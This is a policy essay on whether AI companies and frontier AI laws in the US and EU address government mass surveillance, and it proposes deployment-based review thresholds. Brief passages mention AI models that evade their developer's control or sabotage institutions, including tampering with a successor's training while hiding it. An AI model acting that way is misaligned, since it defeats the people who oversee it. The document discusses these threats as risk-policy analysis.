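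One can accept the case against Anthropic without much trust in the current administration. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military a product it comes to depend on while keeping control over which lawful missions it can be used for. A general who planned an operation around Claude would have reason to be angry if the model refused halfway through. That risk was limited because Anthropic could not access the Pentagon's systems and offered to help it move to another supplier, but Claude's training could still lead it to refuse at a bad moment.

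Anthropic's defenders reply that refusing to sell something is not a veto. Hegseth had other suppliers, as he said himself. This is a good reply, but the same alternatives that make the exclusion easy to justify also mean that it does little to prevent surveillance. If five companies each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. If they agreed among themselves to refuse, the exclusion would become effective, but the complaint that a few executives were overruling an elected government would become much more serious.

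The weight that complaint deserves depends on how good the law is. Amodei argues that mass surveillance with AI is legal only because the law has not caught up. His example is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Congress let these purchases continue when making sense of the records would have taken many analysts, so its inaction is weak evidence that voters accept what AI can now do with the records.

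It also matters who decides what is lawful, and the agency's own lawyers decide first, often in secret. A secret court approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, but in 2015 an appeals court found that the law had never authorised it. A supplier that had agreed to "all lawful uses" in 2010 would have had no grounds to object to the collection, and would probably not have known about it.

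Experts on military technology are divided. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the quarrel was mostly about personalities and politics, and that the Pentagon's policies on AI and autonomous weapons were sufficient. He may well be right about weapons, since the Pentagon has had a detailed policy on them for over a decade, but that doesn't resolve the concern about purchased data. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thought neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well-intentioned, was a good choice to write the rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but blamed the lack of clear rules for the distrust behind the dispute.

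A company could partly meet the democratic objection by making its restriction temporary. It could refuse to support mass domestic surveillance until Congress passes a law on AI and bought data, and then follow that law. This would not satisfy someone who thinks the surveillance is wrong whatever Congress decides, and Congress might take a very long time to act. But a temporary restriction is easier to defend than a permanent private rule, and it would put some pressure on legislators, who ought to make the decision.

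The argument for deferring to elected governments doesn't apply to unelected ones. A company that refuses to work for the police in Xinjiang isn't overriding the will of the voters, and companies already make this kind of judgment. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The difficulty with refusing such governments is practical, because the Chinese police can use DeepSeek and never have to accept an American company's terms.

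## What the law counts as a catastrophic or systemic risk

Anthropic's critics want AI companies to leave decisions about surveillance to the law, so it matters what the law covers. Three American states now regulate frontier AI, and none of them includes surveillance in its definition of catastrophic risk. The European Union's definition is much wider and includes harm to fundamental rights, but it covers only risks from the most advanced models. The EU deals with surveillance mainly through separate rules on how people use AI, and those rules don't bind intelligence agencies.

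### The American definition

Under California's SB 53, a large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, sets a bar of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

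- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

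A threshold of 50 casualties is far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the size of the harm is not the main obstacle to covering repression. Suppose a foreign security service uses an American model to rank a city's residents by their hostility to the government. It detains the top 1,000, and 60 of them die in custody over the next year. That is enough deaths to meet the threshold, but they occur on different days and in different cells, so a court might well count 60 incidents instead of one.

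Even if guards killed all 60 people in a single massacre, the case would fall outside the definition. The model did not help with a listed weapon or evade anyone's control. The law would cover a model that killed 60 people on its own initiative, without human oversight, but here the model chose the victims and officers gave the orders.

The list of crimes also omits the ones closest to surveillance. Illegal wiretapping, stalking and false imprisonment are crimes in California, but an AI agent could commit any of them without meeting the definition. If the agent broke into phones to collect people's messages, that would be a cyberattack, but it would still meet the definition only if the developer foresaw 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

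The exclusion for the federal government makes little difference at present, because surveillance already falls outside the definition for these reasons. It would matter if California added surveillance to the list of causes, since the law would then cover local police and foreign governments but not the NSA, as long as the NSA obeyed the law. As the phone-records programme showed, it can take years to find out whether an agency has obeyed the law.

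The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A standard estimate of the operations used in training is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the Chinese monitoring tool's code, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. Adding surveillance to the law's list of causes would not bring a small model like this one under the law.

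One duty in SB 53 is relevant to surveillance. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use, which would include a ban on tracking people without their consent. But "generally" seems to exclude terms that a company negotiates with a single customer, such as Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon. The law would then require companies to disclose rules that were already public, but not the exceptions they make for governments.

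#### New York and Illinois

New York's original definition, in the RAISE Act the governor signed in December 2025, set a threshold of 100 casualties but covered any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That would have included unlawful imprisonment. The model still had to act without meaningful human intervention, so the definition would not have covered the security service in the example.

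In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that replaced this definition, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same threshold, causes and exclusions as California's. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical".

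Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028 to check its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and published reports. Those rules are about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant without examining surveillance.

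These laws make a promise in a framework more binding than one in a usage policy. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for each further violation. A company that changes its framework significantly must publish its reasons within 30 days, a rule that did not apply when Google deleted its pledge on surveillance.

But the penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. All three laws define a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so it isn't clear that a state could enforce a chapter on surveillance that a company added voluntarily. OpenAI can avoid the question because it keeps the framework it wrote for regulators separate from its own.

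The states could still change the definition of catastrophic risk. California's review process is the least likely to lead to a change. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover catastrophic risk. New York's regulator can recommend any change to the act in the annual reports it must publish from 2028, and the Illinois bill provides for similar reports by 2029.

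#### The federal bills

Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

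The bills would give the government much more power than the state laws do, but mainly at the same point, when a company wants to release a model. Testing a model at that point doesn't show a government evaluator, or the company, who will use it. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could help someone harmed by a model that went out of control, but it would do little for someone a police force used the model to find, because the model would have done what its user intended.

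### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread widely through the businesses that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

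Fundamental rights in EU law include privacy, the protection of personal data, and freedom of expression and assembly. The Act's preamble gives privacy harms that threaten democratic values as an example of a systemic risk. The Act's definition therefore covers the loss of political freedom, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out.

However, the EU requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced models. A company could therefore argue that reading a population's messages is not a systemic risk, however much harm it does, because a cheap model can do it. The argument would be much weaker for tasks that only the strongest models do well. The EU has dropped the severity requirement that keeps surveillance out of OpenAI's framework, but it still separates frontier capabilities from ordinary ones.

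#### Counting users

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Llama 3.1 8B falls well below this too. The European Commission can add other models by weighing the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these are technical, such as the number of parameters and test results, but one is the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also consider the number of registered individual users, for which the annex gives no figure.

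The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, relies much more heavily on reach. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the Commission has designated such a service, its owner must assess each year the risks it poses to privacy, free expression and elections, among other things. The owner must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. These duties apply whether or not the service uses advanced technology. A chatbot could qualify if it works as a search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU.

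This is a useful precedent because it shows that a legal duty can start at a certain scale of use even when the technology is ordinary. But both laws measure scale by the number of users, which is sensible for propaganda but not for surveillance. An interior ministry that uses a model to monitor 50 million residents is one business user, while 10,000 small firms that use it to write invoices are enough for the presumption in Annex XIII. For surveillance, the relevant number is how many people's data the customer feeds into the model, and neither law sets a threshold based on that.

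#### The duty to look for other risks

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk by signing a code of practice. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies based largely on the code, includes concentration of power and threats to freedom of expression among the risks they might consider.

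In METR's template, a company selects additional risks by asking whether each one comes from its models' advanced capabilities, could have a significant impact at scale, and could spread through the businesses that use those models. The company also considers how quickly the harm would occur, whether anyone could repair it, whether it would cause other harms, and whether a few people could do disproportionate damage.

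Surveillance meets these criteria fairly well, since a slow harm can still qualify and a small team can monitor a whole city. The likely obstacle is again the question about advanced capabilities. But under the template, companies also consider how people will be able to use a model, including how many users it has, so the code leaves some room to assess more than test scores.

No company seems to have used this leeway to cover surveillance in its published framework. OpenAI lists only the four required risks in the framework it wrote for these laws. That framework combines the American and European definitions under the term "systemic risk", and the only severity figures it gives are California's. Its description of manipulation mentions undermining democratic processes, which is the closest it comes to addressing political freedom. Anthropic's and Google's own frameworks don't list a general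 risk to fundamental rights either.

Companies may have considered surveillance as a risk and rejected it in reports that only the EU's AI Office can read. OpenAI describes its public document as a summary of the framework it uses for the EU. Under METR's template, companies would publish which risks they considered and why they left some out. Outsiders could then at least see whether a company had rejected surveillance for a reason or had never considered it.

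### What the EU forbids and regulates

Most of the AI Act regulates how AI systems are used, whichever model is inside them, so it can treat a hospital and a police force differently even when both run the same software. Article 5 bans some practices and has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which are legal but come with duties such as keeping records, testing for accuracy and having a person oversee the system.

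The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for Annex III systems until December 2027 at the latest. The Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, and until the end of 2030 for the EU's large migration and border databases. The table shows how the rules apply to the kinds of surveillance discussed so far.

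| Use of AI | Treatment under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people on their behaviour and treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did | Banned | February 2025 |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Banned | February 2025 |
| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a face-recognition database | Banned | February 2025 |
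| Inferring someone's politics, religion or race from their face or other biometric data | Banned | February 2025 |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes | February 2025 |
| Searching recorded footage for a face | High-risk | August 2026, or up to December 2027 under the proposed delay |
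| Profiling people during a criminal investigation | High-risk | The same |

The bans in Article 5 fit the surveillance technology of the 2010s better than they fit language models. Police may not infer someone's politics from a photograph of her face, but the same ban does not cover inferring them from her text messages, which would work much better. If officials then refused her a permit because of the result, they would probably break the ban on social scoring. If they only kept the result on file, they might not break Article 5 at all, though EU data-protection law would still restrict how police process information about political opinions.

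In March 2025, six weeks after the AI Act's bans took effect, Hungary's parliament made it possible to prohibit Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil-liberties groups argued that this broke the ban on live face recognition, since attending a prohibited march is not one of the serious crimes listed in the exceptions. The ban would not apply if police compared photographs afterwards, and the duties for searching recorded footage had not yet taken effect. At least 100,000 people are thought to have marched in Budapest that June. The police later said they would not fine the participants, who were probably protected more by the size of the crowd than by the AI Act.

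#### The exclusion for national security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption also covers private contractors who do such work for the state. If an intelligence agency shares its system with the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use, because the system is no longer used exclusively for national security.

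The exclusion leaves a large part of the problem uncovered. A European intelligence agency could use a language model to read intercepted messages and rank the senders by political opinion without breaking any of the bans in the table, as long as it did this only for national security. The exclusion would probably also cover Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian phone calls, even though the recordings were in the Netherlands.

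Intelligence agencies still have to obey other laws. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government can't avoid EU privacy law by citing national security when it orders phone companies to hand over everyone's data. If an agency taps cables itself, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply instead. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found Britain's safeguards for bulk interception inadequate, but accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk with adequate safeguards.

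The exclusion applies to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so a developer that sells a model to the public presumably still has to assess the model's systemic risks, including the risk that intelligence agencies will misuse it. If so, that assessment is one of the few parts of the Act that could address surveillance for national security.

### Whether laws on use make thresholds unnecessary

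For police forces inside the EU, a law on how AI is used is better in most respects than a threshold in a company's safety framework. It applies even when a ministry runs DeepSeek on its own servers, where no American company's framework or usage policy has any effect. It also applies to every supplier, so a police force can't avoid it by switching suppliers. And elected governments and a parliament agreed on it, so it avoids the objection that a company has no right to overrule voters.

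The law is much weaker when the government itself wants to break it. Someone has to notice the violation, but police register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and a government that is persecuting its critics is unlikely to want a vigorous regulator. EU institutions can put pressure on such a government, but only slowly. An AI company could stop supplying it within a day, though the government may switch to another supplier, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200.

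The AI Act also does little for people outside Europe. It regulates systems sold or used in the EU, but does not forbid a European company from exporting a system that would be illegal at home. Separate export controls cover some surveillance technology, but a general-purpose language model is hard to control as a surveillance product because it has so many other uses.

Companies have much less law to defer to in the United States, where federal law has no equivalent of Article 5. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company, but agencies have taken the view that they can buy similar data without one. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that federal agencies may keep on how Americans exercise their freedom of speech, but it exempts authorised law enforcement. Some cities and states restrict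 police use of face recognition, but those restrictions don't cover the reading of text.

The case for leaving surveillance to the law is reasonably good for European police but poor for American agencies that buy data, European intelligence agencies, and governments elsewhere whose own laws permit repression. In most of the cases where it is poor, nobody has made a considered public decision about AI surveillance, so a company that sets no limit of its own isn't deferring to one. That still doesn't justify a general capability threshold, since an agency could use a cheaper model. But the new frontier AI laws don't give companies a reason to leave surveillance out of their frameworks, since the American laws took their narrow scope largely from those frameworks.

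## How thresholds could depend on deployment

To cover surveillance in its framework, a company would need a deployment threshold, a trigger based on who uses a model, what data they use it on, how many people it affects and what the consequences are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each already let the circumstances of use change how they handle a risk, but only for risks their frameworks list.

### What the frameworks already consider

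Anthropic's table of risks has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one threshold in it depends on both. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. The same model could be below this threshold when used as a homework helper and above it when used inside an AI laboratory. Anthropic added the category in February 2026. As Williams and Freund explain, at this threshold the company promises only to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring.

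This row covers the danger that an AI will sabotage the institution that relies on it. Anthropic expects this to matter first in AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successor, and later perhaps in governments. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm of this kind less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own use of them. The row would not cover a model that obediently ranked citizens by disloyalty for an interior ministry, because the model would not be sabotaging the ministry.

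Two other parts of Anthropic's policy come closer. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers restrict what insiders can do with it, including the chief executive. Anthropic thereby accepts that someone with lawful authority over a model can be the threat, which is also the problem with a government customer. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't. Anthropic also has an official who reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. A large contract with a police ministry would presumably go through this review, but the policy has no rule on surveillance for the official to apply.

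OpenAI reassesses a model when deployment conditions change significantly, for example when it releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Selling an unchanged model to a security service would not trigger a reassessment unless the sale gave the model a plausible chance of reaching one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. OpenAI also accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard, meaning an argument that the people who get the model won't use it to cause the harm in question. This requires OpenAI to judge its customers, but only on whether they might cause that kind of harm, for example by building a biological weapon.

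Google considers the scope of a deployment when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it thinks small, private deployments may be much less risky than large, public ones. This makes sense for biological weapons, where every extra user might be a terrorist. For surveillance, a private deployment can be riskier, because giving a model to one intelligence agency could affect more people than a popular chatbot does. Google also considers scope only after a model has reached one of its capability levels. If a model hasn't reached any of them, Google considers it acceptable to deploy to any customer.

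The closest precedent for a deployment threshold is in the rules on AI research. One of Google's levels applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" with a substantial effect on the pace of progress. Anthropic and OpenAI also have triggers based on how much AI has actually sped up research. So all three companies accept that a threshold can depend on what happens when people use a model. They can apply these triggers because they can observe their own use of the models. If the customer were an interior ministry, they would need the ministry to tell them how it had used the model and what happened as a result.

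Companies sometimes restrict deployment more broadly. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Such a pause limits how far new models spread, but it doesn't affect the cheap models that customers already have.

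### Proposals for other triggers

Many companies could add a deployment threshold without changing their public commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) points to a footnote that allows companies to define thresholds using "deployment contexts" in the commitments they made at the Seoul summit. The paper also notes that SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, has recommended that frameworks consider these contexts.

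Pistillo proposes a standard list of the simpler abilities that precede dangerous ones, and wider use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The list would make frameworks depend even more on capability. Safety cases would be more useful for addressing harms from surveillance, because engineers normally write one for a particular use and setting.

Companies could also set limits on risk itself. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of a limit, in percentage points, on any increase in the chance that cybercriminals will use a system to cause a given amount of damage. Such a threshold automatically accounts for deployment, because the chance depends on who has the model and what safeguards surround it. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but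 harder to evaluate reliably. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

Companies use capability as a proxy for risk because they can measure it, but capability is a poor guide to the risk of surveillance with cheap models. Facts about the customer would be a better proxy for that risk, and some are also easy to establish. For example, a company can find out whether a ministry seeking a contract has imprisoned its critics before, even though it can't calculate how much its models add to repression worldwide.

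#### Checks on customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the American government to be able to see who was developing advanced AI and to close gaps in its export controls. A scheme built for that purpose would miss surveillance, because reading text takes so little computing. The number of operations needed to run a model is roughly

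2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

If a model with 8 billion parameters read the example city's 2 billion tokens a day, it would use about 10²² operations in a year, roughly a ten-thousandth of California's threshold for training a frontier model. Checking for surveillance would require looking at who the customer is and what it is doing, since the amount of computing is almost no help in identifying it.

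AI companies already check some customers. Anthropic runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which customers can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. It also offers looser terms to some government agencies, but its public criteria for doing so are very general. It may tailor the restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. A deployment threshold would specify what that judgment depends on.

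#### Rules for companies and for governments

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating the largest AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. It argues that much of the risk depends on how a developer behaves, including what it does with unreleased models. This approach could help with surveillance, because a duty on OpenAI as a company could cover the cheap GPT-6 Luna as well as GPT-6 Astra. But Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal for frontier risks, so legislators would have to add any duties about customers.

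Two other proposals from 2025 deal with governments as users of AI. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that companies should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially agents used in government, which could otherwise do things that human officials would refuse to do. In their report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that both government contracts and the principles that models follow include rules against helping anyone seize power. Both proposals could help against a government that breaks the law, but they would do much less about surveillance that the law allows.

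*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a more recent plan from an AI company's leader, concentrates on developers. It bases possible legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of these five principles addresses who may buy a model. This is a little surprising because nine months earlier Amodei had let the government blacklist Anthropic rather than drop the company's ban on mass surveillance of Americans.

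### One model in four deployments

Based on the cases so far, a deployment threshold could depend on five variables: who the customer is, what data it holds, how many people the data covers, what happens to people who are flagged, and whether they can appeal. The two-part rule below is a hypothetical example of how these could work together.

- The company must review a deployment before it starts if an agency that can punish people, or a contractor working for one, will use the model to single out individuals from data on more than 10,000 people. If the agency chose the people for what they say or believe, or for the group they belong to, the review is necessary however few they are.
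- The company must refuse if, in addition, the agency gathered private data without individual suspicion, the people it flags can lose their liberty, and they have no realistic way to appeal.

The table applies the rule to the same cheap model in four deployments. The figures are invented too.

| | Hospitals summarising records | Tax authority screening returns | Police reading public posts | Interior ministry reading private messages |
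|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's power | Can treat people | Can fine people | Can question and arrest people | Can detain people without trial |
| Data | Records that patients gave for treatment | Returns that people must file | Posts that anyone can read | Messages intercepted in secret |
| People covered | 5 million | 30 million | 300,000 | 1 million |
| What happens to those flagged | A doctor looks again | An audit | A visit from an officer, possibly an arrest | Detention |
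| Appeal | Patients can have errors corrected | To a court | Only after a charge | None |
| Result | No review | Review | Review | Refusal |

A threshold based only on the number of people would give almost the opposite of the right result. A limit of 2 million would cover the hospitals and the tax authority but not the police or the ministry.

Measuring the amount of text would not solve this, because the ministry could filter the messages on its own computers with a small open-weight model and send the company only the most suspicious 1%. In the example city, that would be 20 million tokens a day, or about 7 billion a year. The hospitals would send 100 billion if each record ran to 20,000 tokens.

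Numbers are more useful for deciding how thorough a review should be and when to repeat it. If the company repeated its review whenever the number of people the system covered grew tenfold, the police could not start with one city and extend the system to the whole country under the original approval.

Adding up a score for each variable would let a good score on one make up for a terrible score on another. For example, a ministry that read the private messages of 500 journalists and jailed their sources would score well on the number of people watched. Under the rule above, that small number doesn't help the ministry, because it chose the journalists for what they say.

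#### The harder cases

The tax authority fits the definition of mass surveillance fairly well, since it examines everyone, whether or not it suspects them. It would probably still pass the review, because people file returns for this purpose and can challenge the result in court.

But the right to appeal has to work in practice. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a self-learning system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Parents had been able to appeal, but for years the highest administrative court upheld the authority's harsh approach. A reviewer should therefore ask how often appeals succeed, as well as whether people can file them.

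The police deployment is harder to judge because public posts can reveal a planned attack or a planned march, and the review would depend largely on which the police were looking for. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibits customers without special terms from using Claude to track people's online activities without consent or to suggest whom the police should investigate. Cornelißen points out that the ban on tracking covers going through old chat logs to follow individuals as well as watching them live. The invented rule is more permissive than the policy, so it would be useful mainly for agencies that negotiate exceptions.

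A deployment can also cross the threshold without any change to the model. In 2025 the American tax agency agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officers, and health officials agreed to give those officers access to data on 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Courts have restricted both arrangements at various times. If the hospitals in the table shared their summaries, immigration officers could use text written for doctors to find and arrest patients. The company would learn of this new use only if its contract required the hospitals to report it.

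### Customers the company can't see

A deployment threshold can't stop a government from running an open-weight model on its own servers. The developer would have to apply the threshold before releasing the weights, when it doesn't know who the users will be. It would have to withhold every model that can read a text message if it assumed the worst possible user, and it would release every model if it assumed a typical one.

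The developer of an open-weight model controls only what the model can do, so it needs a capability threshold. That threshold should depend on whether the release would give a repressive government abilities it can't already get from a model it can download. The first open model that reads Uyghur and Tibetan well might add a lot, while another small model that reads English or Chinese would add nothing. Developers could test for this by fine-tuning the model before release to see what an outsider could make it do, much as OpenAI plans to do for other risks when it releases weights.

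In classified work, the company knows who the customer is but not what the customer is doing. Anthropic can't read the prompts on the Pentagon's classified systems, so it could not tell whether a project that began with 10,000 people had grown to 10 million. It would have to settle the five facts before signing a contract and rely on someone with access to check them later.

In Britain, inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office already audit how intelligence agencies use bulk data. An inspector could confirm to a supplier, without revealing any operation, that an agency was keeping to the agreed description. This depends on independent inspectors, which the most repressive governments are unlikely to have.

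Amodei recommends embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If their job included government contracts, they could check whether the company had reviewed a customer honestly, but they would not know what happened inside the ministry.

### Customers who hide what they are doing

With a limit of 10,000 people per account, customers would have an incentive to stay just below it. The ministry could avoid a review by covering its city of a million with 102 accounts of up to 9,900 people each. Banks have long faced the same problem. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. Anthropic similarly forbids customers to create multiple accounts to avoid detection, or to resell access to Claude without permission.

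For the limit to work, a company would have to count people by the agency that ultimately receives the results, not by account. It could probably spot 102 accounts that used the same instructions. It would have more trouble if the ministry divided the work by task, with one AI company transcribing the calls, another translating them and a third ranking the speakers. None of the three would see the whole system unless they shared information about their customers, which competition and privacy law might not allow.

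A ministry could also pose as a market-research firm. Anthropic has seen government propaganda offices use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and such offices could probably invent a company too. Checking documents would expose the clumsier attempts, but a real contractor can still lie about the purpose of its work.

Any attempt to find such customers will produce many false alarms. Suppose a company has 100,000 business customers and 20 of them are secretly doing surveillance for a government. A check that catches 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 18 of the customers doing surveillance and about 2,000 who aren't. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, because so few of the customers are doing surveillance.

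The company can tolerate this more easily than the city can, because a flag first leads to a request for more information. If each case took 20 hours to resolve, about 20 full-time employees could handle them all in a year. A large AI company could afford that, though a small one could not.

### The burden on harmless uses

A hospital should not have to explain to an AI company why it reads medical records. The hypothetical rule exempts hospitals because they can't punish their patients. It also exempts work that doesn't single out individuals, such as counting flu cases in each district. Anthropic makes similar exceptions for aggregated or anonymised analysis and for monitoring that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a bank account.

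Reviews would still delay some valuable work. A child-protection service that can remove children from their homes would need a review before it used a model to search its files for signs of abuse, and a child could be hurt while the service waited. The company could let such agencies start immediately and review them within a month. It would be unwise to make the same exception for an interior ministry, which could do a great deal of damage in that time.

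Lighter duties may be enough where the main danger is a wrong decision about one person. For areas such as credit, housing and public benefits, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and requires the customer to tell the person affected that AI was involved. Telling people also makes an appeal more realistic, because they can't challenge a use of AI they don't know about.

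#### When the company's monitoring is itself surveillance

To find out whether a customer is reading people's private messages, an AI company might have to read those messages too. It would then hold information about people who had no dealings with it, and a government could demand that information.

Companies already analyse private conversations on a large scale. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) studied 250,000 conversations from a single week to learn how people used Claude for politics. About 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules, which would be about five conversations in a sample of that size. The study had a good purpose, but most people would be alarmed if a government searched that many private conversations, nearly all of them innocent, for political content. The main difference is that Anthropic can close an account but can't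 arrest anyone. This difference is not absolute, since OpenAI may report users to the police in extreme cases.

A company could limit the danger by recording how a customer uses the model and deleting the text. An automated monitor could estimate how many different people appear in the customer's data and whether the model scores each of them. This would give the company much of what it needs to apply the threshold, but it would still have to ask the customer what happened to the people with high scores.

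### What a company could measure

Pre-release tests can't measure any of the five variables, but they can show how much refusing a customer would matter. A company could compare its model with the best open-weight one on irony, minority languages and pseudonymous accounts. If the two did equally well, a refusal would mostly just keep the company from taking part. If the company's model did much better, a refusal would deny the ministry something it could not easily replace.

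Evidence about capability can also arrive much faster than evidence about customers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in a coming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, relying on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days. A company could not investigate an interior ministry that quickly, and it would get most of its information from the ministry itself.

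Before signing a contract, the company could still verify the agency's identity and legal powers, ask where the data came from and how many people it covers, and read what courts and human-rights groups have found about the agency's past conduct. Where courts publish their results, the company could also judge whether an appeal is likely to protect people. Chinese courts convict almost every defendant, which suggests that an appeal there would offer little protection.

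After deployment, the agency could regularly report how many people the system covered, how many it flagged, what happened to them and how often officials rejected a flag. If officials accepted 998 of every 1,000 flags, either the model would be extremely accurate or officials would not be checking its work. The agency could find out which by adding some flags that it knew to be wrong. If officials accepted most of those too, the company should treat the system as fully automatic, because the review would be missing most errors.

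A violation rate like Anthropic's 0.002% would be a poor measure of surveillance because one ministry among 100,000 business customers is only 0.001% of them, however many people it watches. The study also describes Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, whereas a ministry processing millions of messages would be more likely to connect its own software to the model.

It is also unclear who would check the company's decisions. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" in its framework because it sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. With a deployment threshold, it could also lose a contract by judging that a customer's use crossed the threshold. To check such a decision, outsiders would need to know the facts behind it, whereas they can test a biological safeguard by attacking the model.

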